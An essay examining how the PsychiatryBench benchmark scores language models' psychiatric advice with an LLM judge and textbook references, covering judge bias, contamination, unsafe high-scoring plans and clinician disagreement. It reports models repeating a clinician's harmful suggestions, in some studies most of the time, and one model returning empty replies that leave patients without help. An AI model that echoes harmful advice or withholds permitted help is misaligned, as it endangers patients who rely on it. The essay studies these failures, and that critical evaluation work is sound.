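A judge that marked every answer as correct would get 50%, and one that ignored the reference and used only its own knowledge would get close to 0%. The 36.2% therefore means that Llama often relied on what it had learned in training. When the replacements matched the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared.

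A reference answer is meant to let Llama grade by comparison instead of relying on what it learned in training, and this partly works. The comparison is easy when the reference agrees with what Llama learned, but when the two conflict, Llama tends to fall back on its training.

Such conflicts are likely in PsychiatryBench. Three of the books used for its open-ended items were published between 2002 and 2011, before DSM-5, and diagnoses and preferred treatments have changed since. Textbook answers are rarely absurd, though, so the results with plausible replacements, where Llama lost between 0.2 and 13.2 points, are the better guide. A management plan is also much harder to compare than a single fact, and Lee and colleagues did not test anything that long.

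A better judge would help. Even with random replacements, GPT-5 lost less than three points on every collection. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions with random replacements, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Asking judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem. PsychiatryBench used Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, and required it to answer with only a number.

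Besides comparing each candidate answer with the reference, the judge in PsychiatryBench, Llama, has to assess whether any extra material in the answer is medically accurate. When the reference doesn't mention that material, the assessment depends on Llama's own knowledge, which is weaker than that of many models it grades. Llama scored 66.5% on the mock exams, where the best model scored 80.4%, and it came last of the fifteen models on extended matching.

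The results show no obvious sign that Llama favoured its own answers. On the seven tasks it judged, it ranked from 7th to 15th, averaging about 10th. It also averaged about 10th on the five measures that needed no judge. This is only a rough check, because the tasks test different skills and a bonus of a point or two would be hard to see.

Circularity can also do harm because language models learn from much of the same text, so the judge may share a contestant's mistakes and let them pass. Fouda and colleagues recommend keeping judges and contestants strictly separate, which would prevent self-grading but not shared mistakes. In the journal version, they accept that reference answers reduce the circularity without removing it, and they call independent validation by panels of psychiatrists essential.

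### Textbooks in the training data

The models may also have been trained on the answers. Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, which probably include many of the thirteen books. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making the model better at psychiatry.

Similarity scoring is especially vulnerable to memorization. The reference answer in the dental case is the textbook's own discussion, so a model that has memorized the page can reproduce the points the judge checks for, including some that another expert might not have made. This gives it an advantage over a model that works out an equally good plan from scratch.

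Fouda and colleagues argue that the benchmark remains valuable because its tasks have new formats that require models to apply knowledge, not just recall it. This argument is most convincing for Clinical Approach, whose questions are new. It is weaker for items like the dental case, which pair a published case with its published answer. The researchers did not measure the contamination, so nobody knows how many points it added or whether it helped some models more than others.

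Fouda and colleagues suggest testing models on newly written cases, or on material that appeared after a model's training ended. In the journal version, they also suggest using unpublished clinical material. They considered paraphrasing the existing items but decided this would make the cases less authentic. Paraphrasing might not have helped much, because the judge ignores wording and a model could still remember which points the textbook makes.

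## What unsafe advice can a high similarity score hide?

A judge can compare two texts correctly and still give a dangerous plan a high score. Similarity depends on how much of the expert's answer appears in the model's answer, but one extra line of advice, or the right steps in the wrong order, can harm a patient.

### Counting clinical statements

Precision and recall work on clinical statements, such as "check her kidney function", as well as on words and drug names. Suppose someone splits both answers into separate statements and marks the ones that match. If the reference answer has R statements, the candidate answer has C, and M of them match, then:

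recall = M / R

precision = M / C

F1 = 2M / (R + C)

C isn't in the formula for recall, so a model can add anything it likes without lowering its recall.

Take a constructed case. A woman with bipolar disorder has been depressed for a month. She takes lithium, and her back hurts. The expert's plan has eight elements:

1. Ask about suicidal thoughts and agree on a safety plan.
2. Continue lithium.
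3. Measure her lithium level today.
4. Check her kidneys and thyroid.
5. Add quetiapine.
6. Offer psychological therapy.
7. Involve her husband, if she agrees.
8. See her again in a week.

The table shows how five possible answers would score.

| Answer | How it differs from the expert's plan | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds daily ibuprofen for her back | 100% | 88.9% | 0.94 |
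| B | Replaces quetiapine with lamotrigine | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.88 |
| C | Leaves out the suicide question and safety plan | 87.5% | 100% | 0.93 |
| D | Leaves out her husband | 87.5% | 100% | 0.93 |
| E | Adds advice on sleep, exercise and alcohol | 100% | 72.7% | 0.84 |

Answer A has the highest F1, but following it could give her lithium poisoning. According to the official US label for lithium, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised in 2018), the therapeutic range is a blood concentration of 0.8 to 1.2 mEq/L, and toxic levels start at 1.5. If her level today is 1.0, a 50% rise would make it toxic. Severe toxicity can cause seizures, coma and death, and there is no specific antidote.

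Ibuprofen is one of the painkillers called NSAIDs, which can raise lithium levels. DDInter's *Interaction between Ibuprofen and Lithium carbonate*, an entry in a drug-interaction database, rates the combination "Major". The painkiller probably reduces blood flow through the kidneys, so less lithium leaves the body. Doctors have published numerous reports of lithium toxicity, sometimes severe, after patients started an NSAID.

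A careful doctor could sometimes prescribe lithium and ibuprofen together, since the FDA label calls for frequent blood tests and a change of dose when necessary. But answer A calls for measuring her lithium level only today, before the ibuprofen has affected it, and doesn't tell her what symptoms to watch for. Under another FDA label, doctors should warn patients and their families that if symptoms such as vomiting, tremor or drowsiness appear, the patient must stop taking lithium and call the doctor.

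Answer B is a reasonable plan that a psychiatrist could defend to a colleague, unlike answer A. Quetiapine and lamotrigine are both first-line options for bipolar depression, and doctors can add lamotrigine to another drug. There are still arguments for the expert's choice. Guideline Central's (2026) comparison of two guidelines lists quetiapine with lithium among the combinations that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends, but lists lamotrigine only with quetiapine or valproate. Lamotrigine also takes weeks to reach a full dose, because raising it quickly can cause a dangerous rash.

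Answers C and D get identical scores because every statement counts the same. But leaving out the suicide question could mean that nobody finds out she is planning to kill herself, while leaving out the husband might make her recovery a little harder.

F1 includes precision, so unlike recall it penalizes additions, but it penalizes harmful and helpful ones alike. Answer E gives three pieces of sensible advice that the expert didn't mention, and it scores 10 points lower than the answer with the ibuprofen. The penalty for a single addition also shrinks as the plan gets longer. If the expert's plan had 20 elements and a model matched all of them but also added ibuprofen, its F1 would be 40/41, or 0.98.

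### What the judge may penalize

An LLM judge can grade an answer without counting statements, and many models would detect the well-known interaction between lithium and ibuprofen. Whether that interaction would lower the score depends partly on the judge's instructions. Fouda and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each open-ended task in PsychiatryBench, and the prompts have different rules on additions to the reference answer.

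| Task | Sound additions | Wrong or unsafe additions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | No penalty | No explicit rule |
| Treatment | No penalty | No explicit rule |
| Clinical Approach | No penalty | No explicit rule |
| Treatment Follow-Up | No penalty | "may lower the score" |
| Management Plan | No penalty | "should lower the score" |
| Mental QA | Judge checks that the answer avoids irrelevant detail | No explicit rule |
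| Sequential QA | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

Not penalizing sound additions is sensible, since it protects answers like E. It also makes the score behave more like recall than like F1.

The diagnosis and treatment prompts exempt an addition from penalty only if it is medically accurate and relevant to the case. A careful judge could infer that an inaccurate addition should lose points, and both scales mention "significant inaccuracies" at 50. But accurate advice can still be unsafe. Ibuprofen relieves back pain and the patient has back pain, so recommending it arguably meets both conditions, even though it is dangerous for her, only because of another drug she takes.

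The follow-up prompt has a weak rule about additions. An addition counts against the answer only if it is "significantly contradictory or inappropriate", and even then the judge may choose not to lower the score. Patients in the follow-up task have already started treatment, so a new drug is especially likely to interact with an old one.

Only the management prompt mentions unsafe suggestions, and it doesn't specify how many points to deduct for them. If the judge would have given answer A 100 but takes off 10 points for the ibuprofen, answer A gets 90, the score for a plan with "only slight gaps". Answer B lacks one of the expert's eight elements, so it would probably get 75 or 90, and the unsafe answer A would still tie with it or beat it.

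Since the judge never sees the case, it could spot the problem here only because both plans happen to mention lithium.

### Would the judge recognize harmful advice?

All these rules assume that the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, can recognize a harmful suggestion. Some indirect evidence suggests that it often accepts one instead. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with a clinician's thoughts on each. In one version, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient. The researchers counted how many of these steps the models repeated in their recommendations.

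| Potential harm of the clinician's step | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 91.5% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 90.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 82.0% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Llama was one of the two worst models in the study. A model that repeats a colleague's bad idea when giving advice might still mark it down when grading, but Lopez et al. didn't test this. Still, a model that repeats four out of five severely harmful suggestions doesn't seem like a dependable safety check.

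In the same study, the models' recommendations overlapped much more with the expert's when the clinician was an expert with the right diagnosis. The share of replies that had at least three next steps in common with the expert's list rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Some of that increase was probably better reasoning and some was copying, but the researchers found the two hard to separate. A model's tendency to repeat what it reads can therefore raise its overlap with an expert in one case and lead it to recommend something lethal in another.

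### The dental abscess answer

Fouda and colleagues published four worked examples with the judge's scores, and two of the answers that scored 90 have problems a clinician would want to discuss.

The first is the plan for the 34-year-old woman with a dental abscess and a phobia of dentists. The textbook explains at length how to treat the phobia, mainly by exposing her to what she fears in small steps. She might look at pictures of dentists, then visit a surgery, then sit in the chair. But the textbook adds that the abscess "needs to be treated in the first instance", under sedation or a general anaesthetic if necessary, before this therapy can begin.

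Claude Sonnet 4.5's plan includes nearly the same steps in a different order. It starts with antibiotics and painkillers, which are meant to allow time for psychological treatment "before definitive dental treatment becomes necessary". Sedation or a general anaesthetic comes later, if psychological approaches aren't enough.

The patient already needs definitive treatment. Antibiotics can hold an infection back, but a dentist usually still has to drain the abscess and then treat or remove the tooth. Psychological therapy can take weeks, on top of the wait for it to start. In the meantime, the infection could return or spread into her face and neck, where in rare cases it can block her airway.

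The score is so high because both answers contain the same statements: "treat the abscess", "treat the phobia with gradual exposure", "consider sedation" and "find a dentist who is used to anxious patients". A set of statements has no order, so "abscess first, then phobia" and "phobia first, then abscess" match perfectly. The management prompt may make this more likely, because it allows a score of 100 "even if wording or order differ". Fouda and colleagues may have meant sentence order, but a judge could easily take it to include the order of treatment.

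Sonnet's plan has one serious flaw, which its score of 90 doesn't show, but it is otherwise decent. It treats the infection and the pain straight away, which the textbook's answer doesn't spell out, and it recommends a dentist with experience of anxious patients. The woman's last dental infection, when she was 16, settled with antibiotics. A doctor in the emergency department who read the plan would probably book an urgent dental appointment anyway.

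Neither answer mentions checking for signs that the infection is spreading, such as fever, swelling or trouble swallowing. The judge has no reason to deduct points for an omission that the reference answer shares. Another published example has the same problem. Sonnet recommends propranolol to a man who is terrified of giving a speech, and the judge gives the answer 95. Propranolol can trigger a life-threatening attack in someone with asthma, and the case doesn't mention whether he has it. The textbook recommends the same kind of drug, and neither answer suggests asking about asthma.

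### The delusional disorder answer

The other patient is a 45-year-old man who has moved house repeatedly over 20 years. He believes that someone keeps telling his neighbours he is a paedophile, and that they spy on him to drive him away. He is increasingly low and says he can't face moving again. The textbook's preferred diagnosis is persistent delusional disorder.

The textbook's answer on treatment starts with the risk that the patient will harm himself or somebody else. The doctor must consider this risk because of the patient's low mood and beliefs, and the patient may need to go into hospital if it is high. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer starts with the idea that the patient may benefit from "a move to a new area" to escape the persecution he perceives.

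He has been doing this for 20 years. Each time he moves, he acts as if the persecutor were real, and each time he comes to believe the persecutor has caught up with him. One question earlier, Gemini had itself listed his frequent moves among the things that may be keeping the delusion going.

The textbook also raises the possibility of time away from home to give him a break, but only as a temporary stay, and it warns that his suspicions may transfer to the nurses or other patients. Gemini's answer also notes that another move may not work in the long term. Like the textbook, it recommends an antipsychotic and psychological therapy. It also mentions compulsory treatment under the Mental Health Act if he becomes a risk to himself or others.

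That last point is not a risk assessment. The textbook requires someone to find out now whether he is suicidal or might attack a neighbour. Gemini's answer treats risk only as something that could arise later, and none of its replies about him suggests asking about it.

The prompt was partly at fault. It asked the model to cover "location-based options" and to mention the Mental Health Act if relevant. The textbook uses "location" to mean hospital or home, but Gemini seems to have taken it to mean where the man should live. Gemini may also have mentioned compulsory treatment more because of the prompt than because of any risk to his safety.

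The judge gave the treatment answer 90, which on this task means "Nearly identical clinical reasoning and plan". The sequential prompt has no rule on additions, so the judge had no instructions for handling the move. The answer had something under most of the textbook's headings, which was apparently enough for that score.

In their section on safety, Fouda and colleagues write that models may reinforce delusions, fail to recognize an acute risk of suicide, encourage unhealthy attachment or tell users what they want to hear. They say their scoring doesn't capture these behaviours because it "focuses primarily on semantic agreement with expert references". This seems inconsistent with their abstract, which says the results reveal substantial gaps in safety. Similarity scores can neither establish a safety gap nor rule one out. A low score might come from an unsafe answer or from a safe one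 that the textbook's author didn't think of.

### How often is medical advice harmful?

Fouda and colleagues chose their four examples for being short and clear, so the examples can't show how often high-scoring answers are dangerous. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate for psychiatry. Researchers have measured harmful advice in other areas of medicine, and the best of this work separates harm by addition (recommending something dangerous) from harm by omission (leaving out something the patient needs).

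*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, including cardiology and neurology, but not psychiatry. For each case, the researchers collected a wide range of good and bad actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. The doctor should take any action that scores 7 or more, so omitting one counts as a harm, and should avoid any action that scores 3 or less. An action counts as a severe error only if all three physicians rated its potential harm as severe.

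The study covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, advice in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Harmful additions were rarer, but they can look professional. One patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug, and her skin turned blue, but she wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with other drugs beforehand and checks every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and calling in the oncologist and an allergy specialist.

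The omission figure may overstate how much the models left out. Wu and colleagues say their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. They also warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm to real patients. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the task. But these are a large part of psychiatric care, so omitting them may matter more there than in dermatology.

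Most of the errors are omissions, and these lower a similarity score's recall only if the reference answer includes the missing step. Wu and colleagues had about 42 rated actions per case, whereas a textbook answer is often a paragraph or two. The one for the man with the speech is just three sentences about treatment options.

Recall also has to give the important steps more weight. In their scoring, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. If the suicide question in the bipolar case had a weight of 24 and the other seven elements each had a weight of 1, leaving it out would reduce recall to 7/31, or 23%, compared with 87.5% under equal weights.

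*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the two kinds of harm separately, and all six models it tested had higher average scores for omission. An empty reply scores 4 for omission.

| Model | Average harm by omission | Answers scoring 2 or more for omission | Average harm by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 97.7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 24.0% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 15.9% | 0.27 |
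| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 16.7% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 15.9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 13.6% | 0.16 |

Of GPT-5.2's 125 scores, 18 were for empty replies, which is mostly why it seems to have avoided dangerous advice by giving less advice. Without them, its average for omission would be about 0.65, the lowest of the six models. Excluding them makes sense when judging the model's medical knowledge, but they matter when judging its usefulness, because a patient who gets an empty reply gets no help. The grader was also an Opus model, so Claude's narrow lead over the next three models may not mean much.

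An older study by Draelos and colleagues, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites, found unsafe responses to 222 patient questions in 5% to 13% of cases across four models. These studies used different questions and definitions of harm, so their numbers aren't comparable. None of them suggests that unsafe advice is rare enough for a benchmark to ignore.

### What the average hides

In sequential QA, averaging can hide dangerous advice at two stages. The first is within a single answer, as happened with the ibuprofen, and the second is when that answer's score is averaged with the patient's other scores. If the judge had given the treatment answer for the man with delusional disorder 0 instead of 90, the patient's average would have fallen from 91.7 to 76.7, which is still above 75, the mark for an answer that is "Mostly aligned with correct steps".

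The last step is to average the scores over all patients. On the 337 management plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 88.6 and GPT-5 scored 87.9. If two more of Sonnet's plans had been dangerous enough to score 0 instead of 90, its average would have dropped to about 88.1, and it would still have ranked first.

This assumes that the judge detects the danger and lowers the score sharply. If it takes off only 10 points, as in the ibuprofen example, Sonnet could have put unsafe advice into 20 more plans and still finished ahead of GPT-5.

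The rates from Wu and colleagues come from other specialties, but they give a sense of scale. Two hypothetical models would each average 90 if their plans were safe, but the first makes a potentially severe error in 2.9% of the 337 plans (about 10 patients) and the second in 24.6% (about 83). If each error lowers a plan's score by 10 points, the first model averages 89.7 and the second 87.5. The second model makes potentially severe errors for more than eight times as many patients, yet it scores only about two points lower. Checking each model's lowest-scoring plans might not reveal the problem either, because a plan that started at 100 and lost 10 points for unsafe advice would still score 90.

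## When does a similarity score mark down a sound answer?

Similarity scoring can also give a good answer a low score. In one of the four worked examples that Fouda and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a diagnosis that fits the patient well and explained why, but the judge gave the answer a score of 30.

### The boy with obsessions and tics

The patient is a 12-year-old boy who compulsively counts objects, washes his hands and checks door locks. He is afraid of germs and sometimes has a facial tic. He has had shorter episodes before, always in winter or early spring, but this one has lasted six weeks. He often gets strep throat, most recently two months ago, and a blood test shows raised antibodies to the bacteria. The question is "What is the differential diagnosis?"

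Sonnet's answer ranks PANDAS (pediatric autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders associated with streptococcal infections) first. In this condition, a child suddenly develops obsessions or tics after an infection like this boy's. The answer cites his age, the antibodies, the timing of the infections and the way his symptoms come and go. It then lists four alternatives, including ordinary obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and Sydenham chorea, a movement disorder that can follow the same infection. It also recommends a throat culture and checks on his heart and nervous system.

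Doctors still argue about PANDAS, partly because strep throat is so common in schoolchildren that it will sometimes precede a tic by coincidence. But even a psychiatrist who doubted the diagnosis would expect it on the list of possible diagnoses for this boy.

The textbook's answer is a general passage on illnesses that can cause anxiety, from Graves' disease to Parkinson's disease, and has little to do with the patient. It mentions PANDAS once, in a sentence that also covers multiple sclerosis. If mania is counted as part of bipolar disorder, the passage names 12 physical illnesses and three psychiatric disorders. Sonnet names five conditions, of which only PANDAS is in the passage. Recall is therefore 1/15 (7%), precision is 1/5 (20%), and F1 is 0.10.

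Under the instructions, the judge had to check whether the candidate answer included the most likely diagnosis, "if one is clearly indicated" in the reference, and all the major alternatives. The passage doesn't indicate a most likely diagnosis, so Sonnet couldn't get credit for choosing a good one. Sonnet also left out nearly all the alternatives. A score of 30, between the anchors at 0 and 50, is a fair application of those instructions. The rule against penalizing sound additions didn't help Sonnet, because it lost points for omissions.

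The judge could not detect the mismatch because its prompt contains neither the case nor the question. A worse answer could easily have scored higher. A list of thyroid disease, low blood sugar, Parkinson's disease and chronic lung disease would have matched four times as many conditions, even though two of the four are absurd suggestions for a 12-year-old with a fear of germs.

This item may result from how Fouda and colleagues built the benchmark. The 467 diagnosis items use only 123 questions, so many cases share a stock question. Casebooks often follow a case with a general discussion of the disorder, and somebody may have paired this question with a passage under a similar heading. The researchers say they removed ambiguous items, reviewed the rest by hand and excluded child psychiatry. By those criteria, they should have removed this item both because it is ambiguous and because it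 concerns child psychiatry.

A single bad item barely changes an average. If Sonnet had scored 90 here, its mean for the diagnosis task would have gone up by 60/467, or 0.13 points. Ten such items would lower its mean by 1.3 points, and it leads GPT-5 on this task by only 1.7. All models are graded against the same references, so some of the loss cancels out in a ranking, but a model that lists general causes regardless of the patient would lose less than one whose answers are specific to the case. Nobody has reported how many of the references have this problem.

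### References that have aged

A reference answer can be out of date even when it addresses the right question. The case of the man who is terrified of giving a speech comes from a 2009 edition of the same casebook. The reference answer recommends behavioural or cognitive behavioural therapy, with a benzodiazepine or beta-blocker in the short term "or an antidepressant such as imipramine". Imipramine belongs to an older class of antidepressants that are dangerous in overdose. The answer doesn't mention SSRIs, the newer class that doctors now usually try first for social anxiety. Sonnet suggests an SSRI, either sertraline or paroxetine, if the man's anxiety causes problems beyond this one speech.

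The judge gave Sonnet 95, so the old reference lowered its score very little, if at all. The textbook mentions imipramine only as an example of an antidepressant, and SSRIs are antidepressants too. The judge's instructions for treatment items also say not to mark down sound additions.

The age of this reference helps bad answers more than it hurts sound ones. A model that recommended imipramine and never mentioned SSRIs would match the textbook more closely than Sonnet did, and could score 100.

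A sound answer is more likely to lose points when outdated advice is the main part of the reference. If the textbook had said only "prescribe imipramine", the judge could have treated sertraline as the wrong drug. Diagnoses also go out of date. The passage paired with the boy's case refers to "axis I disorders", a grouping that the DSM dropped in 2013. Updating the references would fix this, but psychiatrists would have to reread 1,503 open-ended answers every few years.

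### Cases with more than one good plan

Even when the reference is current and answers the right question, other answers may be just as good. For a man with a first episode of moderate depression, one psychiatrist might prescribe sertraline, another might refer him for cognitive behavioural therapy, and a third might explain both and let him choose. All three plans are reasonable. But if the first psychiatrist wrote the reference, the second psychiatrist's plan might get only 50 because it lacks the reference's key treatment.

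A single reference answer usually commits to one treatment, so a similarity score can mark down an answer that recommends another acceptable one. Better editing can't solve this, because the reference has no error to fix. A rubric could list several acceptable treatments. The problem matters more when psychiatrists would often give different answers to the same case.

### Do psychiatrists agree on the diagnosis?

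About fifty years ago, psychiatrists often disagreed about diagnoses. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a joint US–UK project which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. Differences between the patients can't fully explain this, because American and British psychiatrists also disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews in a 1971 study cited by Lin (2026) in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. The profession responded with explicit diagnostic criteria, beginning with the third edition of the DSM.

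Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials of some of its criteria. The trials used a test-retest design, in which two clinicians interviewed and diagnosed the same patient independently at different times. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Kappa was 0.28 for major depressive disorder, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* lists this figure among the criticisms of the trials.

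These kappas are easier to interpret as probabilities. Suppose each clinician diagnoses a disorder in a share p of the patients. If the first clinician has diagnosed it in a particular patient, the chance that the second will too is:

chance of a matching diagnosis = p + κ × (1 − p)

If p is 30% and kappa is 0.28, the chance that the second clinician agrees with the first clinician's diagnosis of depression is 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about 50%. With a kappa of 0.78, it would be about 85%. At the lower kappa, a model exactly as good as the second clinician would therefore miss about half of the first clinician's diagnoses of depression.

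Experts should agree more on textbook cases than clinicians do in test-retest trials. In a trial, patients may feel different at the second interview or tell the second clinician something new. Two experts reading the same written case have the same facts, and its author has usually chosen a patient who illustrates the disorder clearly.

Clinicians can still disagree when they have the same facts. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 clinicians watched filmed interviews with a simulated patient who had depression, mania or schizophrenia. They marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. On average, two clinicians who had watched the same film agreed on 65.4% of the marks.

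A panel of three experts settled on reference marks for each film. The clinicians' most common answer differed from the panel's on 69 of the 300 marks. In 44 of those cases, the panel thought the interview didn't provide enough information to judge the symptom, but most clinicians had marked it as present or absent. Most of the clinicians were trainees, and the panel members taught the rating system, so the panel was probably right more often. Still, a model that always gave the clinicians' most common answer would have lost 23% of the marks.

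Having a language model write the reference wouldn't remove the disagreement either. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automatic raters, which assessed 189 interviews for depression. Among the raters that ranked participants reasonably well, two chosen at random disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a participant. Most of that disagreement arose because some raters flagged more participants than others. When each rater was set to flag the same number, they still disagreed 18% of the time.

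### Agreement on formulation, treatment and risk

A case formulation leaves more room for disagreement than a diagnosis, because it also explains why the person became ill. Evidence on how often clinicians agree about formulations is limited, but one study is encouraging. In *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, two or more experienced clinicians listened to the same interview and wrote their formulations independently. Raters then judged the similarity of pairs of formulations, some about the same patient and some about different patients. The overall reliability was above 0.70.

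That is a fairly easy test to pass. Two formulations of Mrs. R would resemble each other more than a formulation of another patient because both mention her termination and her thyroid, even if they disagreed about which of these made her ill. All the formulations were also psychodynamic, meaning they explained the patient's illness in terms of relationships and inner conflicts. A cognitive behavioural therapist might have explained the same patient differently.

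*Inter‐rater reliability of the Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale (TFQS)* reports an even higher figure, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.93. The ICC, which is similar to kappa but used for numerical ratings, estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the things being rated, and 1 is perfect. But these raters scored the quality of meetings in which hospital teams discussed a patient. They could agree that a meeting went well without accepting the team's explanation of the illness.

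For treatment and safety, the most detailed evidence comes from Jafari and colleagues. They wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot and collected 360 replies from four models. Three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. The ICCs, which measure how closely the raters agreed, still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

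The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. This pattern is too regular to be carelessness. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their marks would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought they deserved.

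Psychiatrists also seem to disagree slightly more when the stakes are higher. Their marks differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). All of these are ratings of chatbot replies, so they are only indirect evidence of how much psychiatrists would disagree over a management plan.

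Suicide risk is also hard to judge. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. One expert could therefore rate a patient's risk as low and another as moderate, and there might be no way to tell who was right. Both would probably still agree that someone has to ask the patient about suicidal thoughts. A reference answer is easier to defend when it requires a step like that than when it requires a particular level of risk.

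### An audit with no answer key

If experts disagree this much, one option is to stop scoring models against an expert's answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) did this with 41 models and 19 case vignettes. They wrote each vignette in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. They followed each version with either an open question about what the model would recommend or a narrower one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. Another model then extracted every treatment named in the 35,055 replies. In a second test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same patients, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice).

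Some types of treatment produced much more agreement than others. The table shows the typical result for the 17 vignettes that described a disorder.

| Type of treatment | Treatments recommended in at least 5% of replies | Share of replies recommending the most popular one |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 7 | 84% |
| Medication | 11 | 60% |
| Apps and digital tools | 12 | 44% |
| Procedures, such as brain stimulation | 3 | 25% |

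The models recommended dialectical behaviour therapy in 98.5% of replies about borderline personality disorder. A single reference answer would probably work well for that choice, but less well for a choice of drug. However, the models are trained on much of the same text, so their answers may agree more than psychiatrists' would. A long reply can also recommend several drugs, so a varied list of drugs across replies doesn't necessarily mean the replies contradict each other.

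The audit also shows how much a good answer depends on the exact question. When a clinician described a patient with OCD, the models recommended the antipsychotic aripiprazole in 85% of replies to the open and medication questions, but rated it −0.3 on average as a first choice. These results are compatible because nearly all the replies suggested antipsychotics only as an addition for patients whose first drug hadn't worked well enough. If one reference listed only first choices and another included back-up treatments, a candidate answer that matched one could score poorly against the other.

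A sound answer can also depend on who is asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. On the open question, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. This may be partly because the clinicians' messages always named the diagnosis, while the patients' messages often didn't. Leaving the drug out of a reply to a patient could be sensible caution, but the reply would lose points against a reference written for doctors.

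The audit has no answer key, so it can't mark down a sound answer for being unusual or show that a popular answer is correct. Flathers and colleagues say their results don't establish what models should recommend. If all 41 models made the same mistake, the audit would record it as a consensus.

### Advice that is wrong on any view

Psychiatrists can disagree about the best plan and still agree that some plans are unacceptable. Flathers and colleagues rely on this agreement in their audit. Their lists include lobotomy and conversion therapy, which they treat as harmful for everyone and use to mark the bottom of the scale, so the audit does have fixed answers for a few treatments.

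It also includes two people who probably need no treatment. One is under ordinary stress, and the models ranked "no treatment" first or joint first in 93% of ratings. The other lost a spouse three weeks ago and is grieving normally. For this person, the models rated supportive therapy at +2.8 and no therapy at +1.8. Some psychiatrists would object to offering therapy for normal grief and others would see little harm in it, so psychiatrists can disagree even about a case chosen for its clear answer.

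Avoiding a recommendation of lobotomy is an easy test, and a model could pass it while making more realistic mistakes. The most important mistakes to catch are usually advice that is wrong for a particular patient, such as adding ibuprofen to lithium without further blood tests, or delaying treatment of an abscess until a phobia improves. Psychiatrists who would choose different drugs for the woman with bipolar disorder could still agree that adding ibuprofen without those tests is a mistake.

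The ratings from Jafari and colleagues are a reason for some caution here, because their three psychiatrists agreed poorly on both the severity and the likelihood of harm (ICCs of 0.19 and 0.16). The psychiatrists might still agree about an obviously dangerous reply, since ICCs also fall when the rated items are similar, and most of these replies may have been fairly safe. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring a unanimous vote for severe errors, which misses some real dangers but makes the ones it counts hard to dispute.

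A similarity score doesn't distinguish disagreements about the best plan from errors. In the bipolar example, the plan with a different but defensible drug got a lower F1 than the plan that left out the question about suicide.

### References from one part of the world

An expert's answer also reflects where the expert works. How people describe distress, what help they seek and what treatment they expect vary between cultures. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly Western, particularly American, textbooks. Only one of the thirteen books comes from a publisher's office in Asia, in Singapore, and its cases appear only in the classification task, which has no written reference answers.

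Some references also assume that particular services exist. The answer for the woman with the dental abscess relies on community dentists who specialize in phobias, and the answer for the man with delusional disorder relies on a community psychiatric nurse to monitor him closely. In a district without such a nurse, a good plan for him might rely on his family and a general health worker. That plan would match less of the reference, even if it was the safest care available there.

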